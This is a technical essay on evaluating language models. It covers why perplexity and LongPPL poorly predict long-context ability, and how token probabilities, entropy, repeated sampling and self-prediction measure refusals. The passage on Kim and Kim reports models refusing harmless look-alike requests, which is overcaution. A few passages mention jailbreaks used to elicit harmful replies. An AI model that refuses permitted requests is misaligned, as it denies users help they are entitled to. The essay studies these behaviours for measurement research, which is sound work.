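In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) removed the differences in vocabulary and training data. They trained the 26 OlmPool models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended their context windows with the same 10 billion tokens of longer text. The models differ in four design choices, including whether three out of every four layers use sliding window attention, which limits them to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

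These choices had large effects on long-context ability. On HELMET, a benchmark that includes retrieval and question answering, scores with 32,000-token prompts ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The researchers then tested how well simpler measures predicted those scores, using R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit to the measure accounts for.

| Measure | R² with HELMET scores |
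|---|---|
| Loss during the context extension | 0.06 |
| Loss at the end of the first training stage | 0.29 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, the best of 11 held-out texts | 0.39 |
| HELMET with 8,000-token prompts, before the extension | 0.32 |

Loss during the extension is the logarithm of perplexity on long documents, the measure developers have relied on, and it was the worst of the four predictors. This must be partly because the models had the same training data and nearly the same design, so their losses varied little. But developers choosing between such designs also have to compare models this similar.

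Bertsch and colleagues report that HELMET, RULER and LongPPL correlate closely. The scores they publish for each model give a correlation of −0.81 between LongPPL and HELMET (R² = 0.65). This is much stronger than the correlation between loss and HELMET, but weaker than the −0.96 that Fang and colleagues found between LongPPL and LongBench.

LongPPL also seems to penalise sliding-window models more heavily than the HELMET benchmark does, so it can mislead someone who compares models with and without sliding windows. All 11 models without sliding windows had a LongPPL below 3.9, and all 15 models with them had one above 4.2. Yet one sliding-window model with a LongPPL of 4.28 had the third-highest HELMET score, 53.7, while a model without sliding windows had a LongPPL of 3.83 and scored only 42.9. The correlation between LongPPL and HELMET score was −0.78 among models with sliding windows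 and −0.62 among those without.

Other researchers already use LongPPL in place of a benchmark. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, computed it for 109 combinations of model size and training budget, with the same key tokens throughout. They fitted a formula that predicts its logarithm from the number of parameters and the amount of short and long text in training. For model sizes left out of the fit, the predictions were within 2% on average. RULER scores generally rose as LongPPL fell over a training run of about 100 billion tokens. This is limited support for replacing a benchmark with LongPPL, because almost any measure that improves with training would show the same pattern within a single run.

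Perplexity on long texts can also improve while the model remains unable to do the task. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, gave Llama 2 7B long sequences of unrelated arithmetic problems with numbers of one to five digits. They extended the model's window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens with position interpolation, which rescales token positions to fit the range the model saw in training. Between positions 8,192 and 16,384, perplexity fell from over 100 to 15.38. On the answers alone it was still about 16, which is worse than the perplexity of 10 that would result from giving each of the ten digits equal probability.

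Perplexity misleads here mainly if the reader compares the extended model with the broken one. The unmodified model had a perplexity of about 2 within its original window, so 15.38 was a sign of serious damage. LongPPL would probably have missed the problem. Each answer depends on the two numbers just before it, so distant text doesn't help to predict it, the LSD would be close to zero, and the answer tokens would not be key tokens. LongPPL tests only whether a model can find distant information, and a model can fail in a long context for other reasons.

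LongPPL also did worse than ordinary perplexity in a test on short texts. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K school mathematics problems with 14 styles of written-out solution, from a bare answer to long chains with irrelevant steps mixed in. They wanted a measure that predicts which style will produce the most accurate model. Lower perplexity of the solutions under the model before this training predicted higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation for LongPPL was 0.60 with a short window of 64 tokens and 0.62 with 256 tokens.

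Prasad and colleagues suggest that a correction for long contexts adds nothing because the solutions fit within the short window. But the average solution was longer than 64 tokens in 11 of the 14 styles and longer than 256 in eight. A likelier explanation is that how well a model uses distant text may have little to do with which solutions it learns from best. Ordinary perplexity was not dependable either. On a set of visual and number puzzles with only four styles of solution, its rank correlation was −1.00, so the styles with lower perplexity produced less accurate models.

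### Averaging or perplexity itself

Fang and colleagues argue that perplexity fails on long texts because the average includes too many irrelevant tokens, not because log-probability is the wrong quantity to measure. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) agree that averaging is a problem but argue that perplexity is also flawed because it combines how confident a model is with how often it is right.

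Veličković and colleagues' result on averaging concerns a copying task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and must write the string out again. Suppose the model can copy one particular string correctly at every length, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. They prove that for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, although its log-perplexity on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, its log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

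The proof starts from an earlier theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to this theorem, if two inputs of the same length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost identical. Flipping one bit in a long enough string is a small enough change, so a model given the changed string still writes out the original, getting only the flipped bit wrong.

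If a model assigns probability 0.999 to each bit it expects in a 1,000-bit string, it assigns 0.001 to a single flipped bit. That error adds 6.91 to the total negative log-probability, and the other 999 bits together add 1.00. The log-perplexity is 7.91 / 1,000, or 0.008, which gives a perplexity of 1.008. With one error in 10,000 bits, the perplexity is 1.002, although the model has failed the task in both cases.

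The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer (the usual design for chatbots) with a method of encoding positions that meets a mathematical condition called compactness. Most current methods do.
- It always writes its most likely token.
- No log-probability can fall below some fixed limit, so that one error can't outweigh any number of correct tokens.
- It copies the first string correctly at every length, however long.

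The last assumption is the hardest to meet because no real model has an unlimited context window. The theorem also doesn't show how long a string must be for the effect to appear. Veličković and colleagues therefore tested Google's Gemma 3 4B and a small transformer they had trained on strings of up to 16 bits. They compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply and the two strings' log-perplexities converged. The results for Gemma were noisier because it sometimes predicted an early stop.

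The argument still holds if the model samples its tokens at random, as long as errors are rare. The chance of at least one error in copying the first string is at most Nγ, so with 1,000 bits and a γ of 0.0001 it is at most 10%. When Nγ is large, the model can't reliably copy even the first string.

Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL averages over far fewer tokens and so wouldn't necessarily hide such errors. But its thresholds don't suit every copying task. In a random bitstring, the evaluator assigns each bit a probability of about 0.5 from nearby text alone, so the LSD can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which is too low for any bit to count as a key token.

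### Confidence and accuracy in one number

The second part of the argument doesn't involve long texts at all. Suppose a model answers questions that have two options, always with the same confidence c in the option it picks, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

| Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
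| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 77% | 0.80 | 0.54 |

Someone choosing between the first two models by perplexity would pick the less accurate one. At a confidence of 0.99, a model needs an accuracy of 89.3% to match the first model's perplexity. The last two rows show the opposite case, where a model with low confidence has a worse perplexity than a more confident but much less accurate one. Veličković and colleagues call this region an "unjustified free lunch" because a model there can improve its perplexity by becoming more confident even as its accuracy falls.

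It is debatable whether this is a fault. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards probabilities that match frequencies, which makes perplexity a good training objective but a poor measure of accuracy. The first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly overconfident, so the first is better for a user who relies on the probabilities. The second is better for a user who sees only the answers.

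To see how often the problem arises in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to determine whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. They saved the model every 100 steps during 5,000 steps of training, then compared each version's log-perplexity with its F1 score, a measure of correct classification. On strings no longer than those in training, the correlation was −0.94, so lower perplexity almost always meant better answers. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the maximum in training, the correlation was positive. The version with the best score on these longer strings had one of the highest perplexities and one of the lowest average entropies, so it was among the most confident.

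This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, but it fits the formula for perplexity. A model can be justifiably confident on familiar inputs and stay confident on unfamiliar ones, where each confident mistake adds a large penalty. LongPPL would not avoid this, because it is still a perplexity. It selects better tokens to score, but an overconfident model can still score worse than a less accurate, better calibrated one.

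### LongPPL applied to a refusal

Fang and colleagues designed LongPPL to score documents someone else has written. A researcher could replace a document's last few tokens with a model's refusal, apply the same formula, and work out from the definition what the result would mean.

LongPPL would give no result for most prompts. If a user asks a 30-token question and the model replies "I can't help with that", the whole exchange fits within the last 4,096 tokens. The evaluator's two contexts are then identical, so every LSD is zero and no token passes the threshold of 2. LongPPL is undefined because its formula divides by the number of key tokens, which is zero. This is true whether the model would refuse every time or only once in a hundred runs.

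With a long prompt, the result depends on where the reason for the refusal appears. Suppose a 20,000-token prompt opens with a company's instruction never to discuss prices and ends with a customer's question about a price. The model replies "I can't discuss prices." The evaluator might give "can't" a probability of 0.9 with the full prompt and 0.05 without the instruction. The LSD is then 2.89, so "can't" is a key token, and it is the only one if the other tokens are easy to predict from nearby text. In that case, LongPPL is the inverse of the tested model's probability for "can't", which is 1.11 if that probability is 0.9. This is the same information as the log-probability of "can't", and LongPPL adds only that the refusal depended on distant text.

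Suppose the same long prompt ends with a request for a computer virus. The evaluator gives "can't" a probability of 0.99 in both contexts because the request is nearby. The LSD is therefore zero and LongPPL is again undefined, although the refusal is almost certain. Even when a refusal does depend on distant text, its LSD can fall below the threshold. If the probability of "can't" is 0.3 with the last 4,096 tokens and 0.95 with the full prompt, the LSD is only 1.15.

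LongPPL also excludes tokens from mistaken abstentions, even though these abstentions are a clear sign that a model has missed distant information. When a user asks about a long report that doesn't contain the answer, "The report doesn't say" is a correct reply. An evaluator given only the end of the report will probably assign that reply a high probability, so adding the rest of the text makes little difference. If the answer is in an early chapter, the full text should make the reply less likely. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its LSD is −1.10, so LongPPL excludes it.

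The evaluator's own rules would also affect the score. If the evaluator would have answered a request that the tested model declined, it may give a token in the refusal a probability of 0.05 with the full prompt. The LCL is then −3.0 and the token doesn't count, however certain the tested model was. A researcher could reduce K to 64, as Prasad and colleagues did, so that more prompts exceed the short window. The LSD might then help locate the part of a prompt that triggers a refusal, but it would still measure a change in the probability of one wording. The LongPPL of a single refusal also can't measure whether a model refuses more often as its prompts get longer.

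## What the probability of a refusal measures

A perplexity close to 1 on a refusal does not establish that the model was certain. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even if the model was unsure at the token where it chose between declining and answering. It also reflects the probability of one wording, which can differ from the probability of declining in any words. Even a high probability of declining may not show anything more, such as that the model doesn't know the answer.

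### One doubtful token in a stock phrase

Suppose a model gives the opening token of a refusal a probability of 0.55. The other 0.45 belongs to "Sure", which would have begun a full answer. After the opening token, the refusal continues with nine stock tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The perplexity of the refusal is

exp(−(ln 0.55 + 9 × ln 0.99) / 10) = 1.07

A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. The refusal has a lower perplexity, so it is more certain than the answer by this measure, even though the model was almost equally likely to refuse or to help.

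Longer refusals make the problem worse. The table shows the perplexity of refusals of two lengths, again assuming that every token after the first has a probability of 0.99.

| Probability of the opening token | 10-token refusal | 40-token refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.55 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.20 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 1.36 | 1.09 |

A 40-token refusal that the model begins in only one run out of 20 still has a lower perplexity than the one-token answer. Repeating the question won't necessarily reveal the model's uncertainty, because if the software always picks the most likely token, the model with a 0.55 probability of refusing refuses every time.

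Refusals and helpful replies can both begin with "I", so the token where the model is uncertain may not be the first one. To measure how firm a refusal was, a researcher has to find the token where the two kinds of reply diverge and read its probability.

### Adding up the wordings

A refusal can also look less certain than it is. Suppose a model refuses a request in 90% of runs, using three wordings that each have a probability of 0.3, and helps in the other 10%. If each wording has ten tokens, its perplexity is 1.13. That is higher than the 1.07 in the earlier example, so judged by perplexity, a 90% chance of refusing looks less certain than a 55% chance.

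The quantity that avoids this error is the refusal probability:

P(refusal | prompt) = Σ P(y | prompt), summed over every complete response y that declines

In the example it is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9. No one can list every possible refusal, so researchers usually list some common openings and add up the probabilities that a response begins with each. This works only if no opening on the list is the beginning of another. The probability of "I can't" already includes every response that begins with "I can't help". If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, adding them gives an impossible total of 1.1 instead of the correct 0.6.

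If neither of two strings is a prefix of the other, they differ at some token and no response can begin with both. Their probabilities can therefore be added without counting any response twice. Different complete responses always meet this condition because each one ends with the end marker.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, summed the probabilities of listed phrases to track models while training them to refuse harmful requests. The list contains both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so the sum counts some responses twice. It also includes "No," and "It is illegal", either of which could begin a correct answer to a question about the law.

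Their measure can still show changes that don't appear in the model's output. The refusal probability for a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers always had the model write its most likely token, so a 10% tendency to refuse would normally never appear in its replies. The refusal probabilities for a harmful request and a similarly worded harmless one also rose and fell together. Double counting could inflate these probabilities, but it is less likely to explain why they moved together.

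### Estimates from the opening words

Many researchers simplify the calculation further by looking only at the first token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* is an influential example of the method, so its formula is worth giving. The 2024 paper chooses a few typical opening tokens for each family of models, adds up their probabilities to get P, and converts the total to log-odds:

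refusal score = ln(P / (1 − P))

A P of 0.55 gives a score of 0.2, a P of 0.90 gives 2.2 and a P of 0.99 gives 4.6. The calculation takes little compute because the model doesn't generate a reply, but it works only if refusals usually begin with the chosen tokens and other replies rarely do.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) checked this condition in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* using WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options and had two models answer each question several times. Llama 3.1 8B began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies with "I". Qwen3-8B began 94.4% of its refusals and 0.8% of its other replies with "I" or "As".

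These figures are less reassuring for Qwen3-8B than they appear. It refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 replies, and 0.8% of the others is roughly 230 replies. As a result, only about 60% of its replies that began with "I" or "As" were refusals, compared with about 87% of Llama's replies that began with "I". The test is also partly circular, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which start with "I".

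Some researchers compare refusal words with words that suggest compliance. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight of each for every model it studies, including "I" and "Sorry" for refusal and "Sure" and "Here" for compliance. The lists leave out some common openings. In the WMDP experiment, 31.2% of Llama's replies that weren't refusals began with "The", which is on neither list.

A longer phrase should identify refusals more precisely than "I" alone. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama 3.2 3B, adding up two versions with different apostrophes. They compared it with labels for the model's full replies to 11,000 prompts, 32% of which the model refused. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals, but its log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample.

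Missing phrases can't explain all of the shortfall. If the measure had ranked the 88% it covered perfectly and the other 12% no better than chance, the AUROC would have been 0.94. The scale of the log-probabilities is also puzzling. Habibi and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the log-probabilities, and the best cutoff between refusals and other replies on one set of prompts was about −28, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion.

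They interpret the low cutoff as a sign that refusal log-probabilities are low even on prompts the model refuses. But a phrase that opens most of a model's refusals can't be that improbable whenever it refuses. The cutoff applies to the linear model's predictions, which extremely negative values on some prompts may have pulled down. The score can help rank prompts, but the cutoff doesn't translate into a chance of refusal.

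Opening phrases may also be less informative for newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares searching for refusal phrases at the start of a reply with judging the outcome.

| Model | Refusal rate from opening phrases | Judged refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway, whereas Opus 5 tended to open its refusals conversationally. This comparison used written replies, but a sum of token probabilities over the same phrases would have the same weakness, because it would measure how likely each model is to open with those phrases. It would overestimate how often GPT-5 mini refuses and underestimate how often Opus 5 does.

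Token probabilities also don't reflect refusals by systems outside the model. In the same paper, a separate classifier stopped 794 of the 7,664 test prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790, so about half of the refusals a user would have seen came from the classifier.

Developers can avoid needing a list by training a model to mark its refusals. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) adds a special token that the model learns to write before it declines, so that token's probability covers every wording of a refusal. The model didn't always refuse after writing the token; it refused in 1,019 cases and answered in 29. Its decisions became more consistent, however. Five replies to the same query were all of the same type for 87% of queries, compared with 81% without the token.

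### Entropy in refusals and ordinary answers

First-token entropy needs no list of phrases, but it mixes doubt about whether to refuse with freedom in how to begin. If the first token settles whether the model will refuse, the two parts add up:

H(first token) = H(refuse or help) + average H(first token, given that choice)

When a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to one refusal opening and 0.45 to one helpful opening, the entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it from the choice between refusing and helping. When it assigns 0.3 to each of three refusal openings and 0.1 to one helpful opening, the entropy is 1.31 nats. Of this, 0.33 comes from the choice between refusing and helping, and 0.99 from the choice among refusal openings (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Entropy is almost twice as high in the second case, even though the model is much more likely to refuse.

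In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim show how large the effect of wording can be. They trained several base models on 1,024 ordinary exchanges and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version of the training data, each refusal opened with a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" before giving a reason. In the other, it gave only the reason. The table shows average first-token entropy on 250 harmful and 250 ordinary requests.

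| Base model | Harmful, stock statement | Harmful, reason only | Ordinary, stock statement | Ordinary, reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Both versions of Llama complied with only 2% of the requests in the harmful set, AdvBench, yet their entropies were 0.04 and 1.11. If these figures use natural logarithms, the choice between complying and refusing can account for at most 0.69 of the higher one. At least 0.42 must therefore come from different ways to begin a reply.

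Whether entropy is lower on harmful requests or on ordinary ones also depends on the style of the refusals in the training data. For all four models, training with stock statements made entropy lower on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, while training with reasons alone made it higher. Anyone who treats low entropy as certainty would conclude that the models trained with stock statements are surer of their refusals than of their answers, and that the models trained with reasons alone are less sure.

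Low entropy didn't indicate better judgement either. Kim and Kim also tested the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo. On one set of these, the Llama version trained with stock statements had an entropy of 0.25 and properly answered 39% of the requests. The other version had an entropy of 0.84 and properly answered 71%.

Few studies take measurements over whole refusals. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Safety Instincts*. They used jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) to produce both safe refusals and harmful replies, then averaged the entropy at every token position.

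| Model | Safe refusals | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

The averages differed by 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations, so the two groups still overlapped considerably. Shen and colleagues conclude that models intrinsically "know" when to refuse. But they also explain that safety training repeatedly exposes a model to a limited set of refusal templates, which concentrates its probabilities on them. That would lower entropy whether or not the model had judged the request correctly, and the experiment with stock statements supports this simpler explanation.

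Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward replies with low entropy, and the share of jailbreak attempts that Llama 3.1 8B resisted rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. Low entropy coincided with refusal often enough on these prompts to serve as a training signal, but a low-entropy refusal isn't necessarily justified on other prompts. The entropy comparison leaves out ordinary answers to harmless questions, so we can't tell from it whether refusals are unusually predictable or harmful replies are unusually unpredictable.

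Two other measurements include ordinary questions, but only at the first token. According to *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the leading token on harmless requests, "Here", averaged only 0.26. The lower average doesn't necessarily mean that the model was uncertain on each harmless request. "Here" would also average 0.26 if the model were certain to begin with it on 26% of requests and certain to begin with some other word on each of the rest.

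*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones, including questions about invented animals and foods. Llama 2 models generally had lower first-token entropy on the answerable questions, but the gap was smaller in chat models than in base models. The results were grouped by type of question, not by whether the model refused. In a chat model, uncertainty about an unfamiliar word may raise entropy while a stock refusal lowers it, so the smaller gap doesn't show that chat models were worse at recognizing questions they couldn't answer.

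None of these experiments compares the perplexity of a model's refusals with that of its ordinary answers. Such a comparison would have to match the replies for length and wording. LongPPL can't replace it because most refusals contain no key tokens.

### Option letters that hide a refusal

On multiple-choice tests, the scoring method can hide a refusal. Researchers often compare the probabilities of the option letters at the first position and record the most likely letter as the answer, without letting the model write a reply.

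Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "I", the start of a refusal, and 0.008, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.002 to the letters A to D. The scorer records A. If it also rescales the four letter probabilities to add up to 1, A appears to have a confidence of 40%, although the model would almost always refuse.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this kind of scoring disagrees with the written reply. They put 414 survey questions on public issues to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, with the options for each question in ten different orders. A classifier trained on labelled replies identified the option each model chose in writing, or marked the reply as a refusal.

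The two methods disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model also had the highest refusal rate, at 51.4%. First-token scoring missed many refusals even though it included the probability of a lettered "Refused" option. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but some replies also began with a word such as "Sure" before naming an option, and the letter with the highest probability at the first position wasn't always the one the model later gave.

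The same problem affected MMLU, a test of academic and professional subjects. The small Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when Wang and colleagues read its written replies and 34.9% when they used first-token probabilities. In "moral scenarios", one of the subjects, the written replies scored lower. The model got no questions right because it refused them all, but first-token scoring still assigned it answers.

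Clearer instructions usually reduced the disagreement, but an example could create a new bias. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", first-token scoring selected C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

These are old models. More recent work tests the effect of forcing an answer but doesn't repeat the whole experiment. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) finds that models tend to refuse more when the prompt doesn't force them to answer. On a task about judging offensive text, Llama 2 13B refused 74.29% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65% of the time when the prompt didn't force an answer.

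Epifantsev and colleagues fixed one weakness of the older scoring method by looking for the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so the first token of a refusal could rank above all four answer letters. The most likely token was still almost always a letter, even on questions that the model refused in most runs when given no answer options.

The instruction to reply with only a letter accounted for most of the difference. In a test on 154 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had mostly refused in open form but answered correctly by letter, the probability of opening with "I" was about 0.5 when the options were listed without that instruction and about 0.05 when it was added. A refusal probability therefore applies to one prompt in one format, and a low value on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that the model would answer the same question in a conversation.

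### Certain to decline, but why?

Even an exact refusal probability would show only how likely the model is to decline a particular prompt under particular settings. A model could refuse each of two questions with probability 0.97, even if it would get one right nine times out of ten when it tried and the other only one time out of ten. Counting refusals over many runs wouldn't distinguish the two questions either.

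First-token probabilities can indicate an upcoming refusal without identifying its cause. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) recorded the log-probabilities of every possible first token of the reply for about 3,000 chats. They then trained a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation by comparing each chat with the three others whose log-probabilities were most similar. For requests that models should refuse, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was at least 0.997 on three small open-weight models. With only the 20 most likely tokens, the score was 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

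The classifier learned from categories based mainly on how the researchers built the chats, so these scores don't directly measure how well it predicts actual refusals. Two other results are more useful for interpreting the probabilities. When a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) said that the assistant could not provide a recipe for Black Forest cake, a request for the recipe produced first-token probabilities closer to those for harmful requests. Some ordinary requests with missing information had the same effect, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" when there was none.

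A model may thus begin its response in much the same way whether safety training, a developer's instruction or a missing sentence prevents it from helping, though only the last is an abstention. The full set of log-probabilities may contain some clue to the reason, but Kainan and Zychlinski did not train their classifier to distinguish between the reasons.

The WMDP experiment gives more direct evidence that a model can refuse questions it knows the answer to. Epifantsev and colleagues grouped the questions by whether Llama 3.1 8B refused them in zero, one to five, or six to ten of ten runs when it was given no answer options. They then compared how often it chose the correct letter when given the options. Accuracy was roughly the same in all three groups, and they found no statistically significant correlation between the number of refusals and correctness. In several subject areas, the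 model did at least as well on the questions it refused most as on those it never refused.

Choosing a letter is easier than answering without options, because a model can guess or eliminate wrong choices, so the result doesn't prove that the model could have answered every refused question in its own words. But the model also had options on the questions it never refused. If ignorance had caused the refusals, it should have been less accurate on the questions it refused most often.

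## Other evidence of how certain a refusal is

Researchers can also repeat a request and count how often the model refuses, ask the model beforehand whether it will refuse, or examine the network's internal activity as it processes the request. The count shows how likely the model is to refuse, regardless of wording, and the model's answer beforehand is its prediction of that likelihood. Internal activity can also provide evidence about why a model refuses, including whether it lacks the knowledge to answer.

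### Repeating the request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counts a flip if a model's 20 replies to a request don't all have the same label, and calls the request unstable if fewer than 80% of those replies have the most common label.

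| Model | Requests with a flip | Unstable requests | Share of replies that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Qwen3 8B refused most often but also had the highest flip rate, so a model's overall refusal rate doesn't show how firmly it refuses each request.

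One differing reply in 20 is enough for a flip, so a model can flip even if it almost always refuses. If it refuses a request with a probability of 0.99, the chance of at least one non-refusal in 20 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Twenty refusals in a row also don't prove that a model is almost certain to refuse, because a model with a refusal probability of 0.86 would produce such a run about 5% of the time.

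Copyright requests were by far the least stable. On average, the most common label covered only 57% of the replies, and 89% of the 112 requests were unstable. For self-harm requests, the most common label covered 99% of the replies and no request was unstable, though there were only 15 such requests. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

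The category figures are approximate, because Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by searching the requests for keywords. They also don't match the paper's totals. Copyright, hacking and misinformation alone would account for about 132 unstable requests, but the paper's highest total for any model is about 125.

Many flips involve a partial reply rather than a full change from refusing to helping. One copyright request received 2 refusals, 11 partial replies and 7 full ones, so most of the variation was in how much the model helped. Across the four models, the average flip rate was 24.9% when refusals, partial replies and full replies were labelled separately. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial replies as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

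### Judge errors and flips at temperature 0

Some flips come from the judge. Llama 3.1 70B also labelled the replies of two of the models, and it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude.

When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop doesn't measure judge error, because some of the discarded replies may be ambiguous and the judges may share some mistakes. But a single wrong label can create a flip, so a judge that mislabelled a random 1% of replies would produce flips on 18% of the requests that a model always refused.

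At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the random seed should make no difference. Larsen still found flips among the five replies at this setting.

| Flip rate at | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
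| T = 1 | 12.6% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The five replies at temperature 0 were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B but for 17.6% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B. Replies to the same request probably differed because rounding in the graphics processors can vary when they handle many requests at once. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the replies then diverge.

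The judge also caused some of these flips. Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore not changes in its behaviour. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 such requests. Larsen ran the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

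Estimating the probability of refusal under the model's own probabilities requires sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 0, a model that is only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply can refuse every time, so sampling shows only what a user would see at that setting.

Larsen also tested how well a single run represents several. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, one reply matched the majority label of five replies in 90.3% of cases, and the majority label of three replies matched it in 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the replies tested are among the five that determine the majority. A majority label also doesn't show how certain the model is, since 11 refusals out of 20 produce the same label as 20 out of 20.

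A stable refusal may depend partly on keywords. Requests with words such as "bomb" or "hack" had slightly more stable labels (correlation 0.18). A simple classifier using only surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, predicted instability with an AUROC of 0.73. All 876 requests were harmful, so the experiment can't show whether the same words also cause stable refusals of harmless requests.

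### Asking the model in advance

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested whether four models could predict their own refusals: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The 300 requests ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and each was worded in three ways. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new context that didn't include the prediction. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

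A model can predict badly because it can't tell the two outcomes apart or because it leans too far towards one prediction. Gondil separates these problems with signal detection theory. The hit rate, H, is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of answered requests for which it had also predicted a refusal. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, are

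d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

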